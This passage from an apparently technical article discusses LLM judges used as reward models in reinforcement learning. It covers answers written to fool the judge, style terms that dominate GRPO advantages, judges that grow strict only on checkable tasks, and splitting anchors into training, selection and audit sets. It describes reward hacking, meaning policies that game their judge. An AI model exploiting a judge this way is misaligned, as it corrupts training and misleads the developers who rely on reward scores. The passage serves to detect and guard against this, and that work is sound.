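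To see whether the program made a difference, they tested the system on 1,000 ordinary answers and 1,000 deliberately defective ones. The table shows how often it gave undeserved credit:

| Type of defective answer | With the program | Without the program |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning but no final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Written to fool the judge | 18.0% | 21.2% |

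On ordinary answers, accuracy was 95.0% with the program and 95.3% without it, so testing on those alone would have made the program look useless. Hiding the target also helped, since undeserved credit for the answers written to fool the language model rose from 18.0% to 22.4% when it could see the target values and the image.

The trained policies also did slightly better than policies that learned only from whether the final answer was right. On three sets of training data, they averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 benchmarks. But these were questions about images, most with definite answers, so the experiment does not show how the method would work for essays.

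Adding the criteria into one reward creates another problem, which *EFRame* (2025) describes for rewards that combine accuracy with features such as length. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and good style earns up to 0.1. If every answer in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only because of style, and GRPO scales up these small differences when it divides by their standard deviation. Style then determines the whole advantage, even though it makes up less than a tenth of the maximum reward. A judge that has drifted on style can therefore steer training on the problems that the policy can't solve.

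Yu and colleagues largely avoid this by giving an answer no reward if it clearly fails an essential criterion. If every answer in a group fails one, they all get zero, and the judge's other assessments don't affect the reward. But when every answer meets the essential criteria, the remaining criteria decide the advantage, and these may be the judged ones. A developer should therefore check the judged criteria separately in groups where the answers tie on the checkable ones.

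### What retraining does to the anchors

An anchor used to train the judge is no longer independent evidence about the judge. The judge may have memorised the answer or learned patterns specific to one collection of problems. It may also have learned to be strict only on answers it can recalculate, while still grading essays on impression.

This can make the correction formula worse than before. Suppose 40% of a policy's essays are good, and the judge passes 90% of the good ones and 50% of the bad ones. Its pass rate is 66%. If its error rates on keyed tasks are the same, the formula gives the right answer:

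$$\frac{0.66 - 0.50}{0.90 - 0.50} = 0.40.$$

The developer now retrains the judge on keyed tasks. It passes only 5% of wrong answers there but grades essays as before, and the formula gives

$$\frac{0.66 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 0.72.$$

The judge has improved on tasks with answer keys and is no worse on essays, yet the estimate for essays is now far too high. New mathematics problems would not reveal this error, because the judge really has become stricter on mathematics. No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether a judge can become stricter only on checkable work. There is some reason to expect it, because the larger judge in Whitehouse's study improved on verifiable pairs but hardly at all on human preferences.

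Anchors can also lose their independence when a developer uses them to choose between judges, even if they never enter the training data. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a judge, all of which pass 30% of wrong answers, and keeps the one that passes the fewest of 200 wrong anchor answers. If the versions' measurement errors are independent, the chosen version will appear to pass only about 24% of wrong answers.

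*When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit this concern. It compares methods for rewriting the software around an AI agent without changing the model. With one model, an existing method gained 6.1 points on the tasks that had guided its changes but only 2.3 on unseen tasks. The paper's own method gained 7.8 points on the tasks that had guided its changes and 9.5 on unseen tasks. It used one set of tasks to find weaknesses and accepted a change only if it raised the score on a second set by more than 5 points. A third set was used only for the final results. The methods also differed in other ways, so the separate sets may not explain the whole difference.

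### Separate sets for training and auditing

A developer who retrains a judge can divide the anchors in a similar way:

1. **Training anchors** serve to update the judge and adjust its prompt.
2. **Selection anchors** serve to choose between versions of the judge and to set pass marks.
3. **Audit anchors** serve only to measure the chosen judge. They include kinds of task that appear in neither of the other sets, such as medical cases with a known diagnosis if the judge trained on mathematics and code.

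All answers to a task and to reworded versions of it should go into the same set. Otherwise the judge can learn the solution in training and appear strict in the audit.

The judge should stay fixed between updates. *Reward Engine* (2026), a system for training agents on open-ended tasks, tests its reward on counterexamples before use, checks every repair against all the cases collected so far, and freezes the reward during use. The same routine suits a judge. When the developer adopts a new version of the judge, they need to link its scores to the old scale again.

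If the audit shows that false acceptance has risen, the developer can stop the run. But once the developer has studied the failed audit items to design a repair, those items belong with the training anchors, and the next audit needs new ones. The same applies if the developer keeps trying repairs until one passes the audit.

These audits use up anchors quickly. Measuring a false-acceptance rate of 30% to within 5 percentage points takes about 320 wrong answers, and a policy that solves 95% of its tasks has to attempt about 6,400 to produce that many. Developers can use fewer anchors by auditing less often and relying on the selection anchors in between, but they may then find a problem late.

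If all the tasks come from one source, errors in its answer keys will affect both the retraining and the audit, even when the two use separate sets. Unfamiliar audit tasks still have definite answers, so they can't show how the judge scores open-ended work. After each retraining, the developer therefore also needs people to grade a random sample of current essays without seeing the judge's scores. If the judge has become stricter on the audit anchors but is as generous as before on those essays, the retraining has not fixed the reward for open-ended work.
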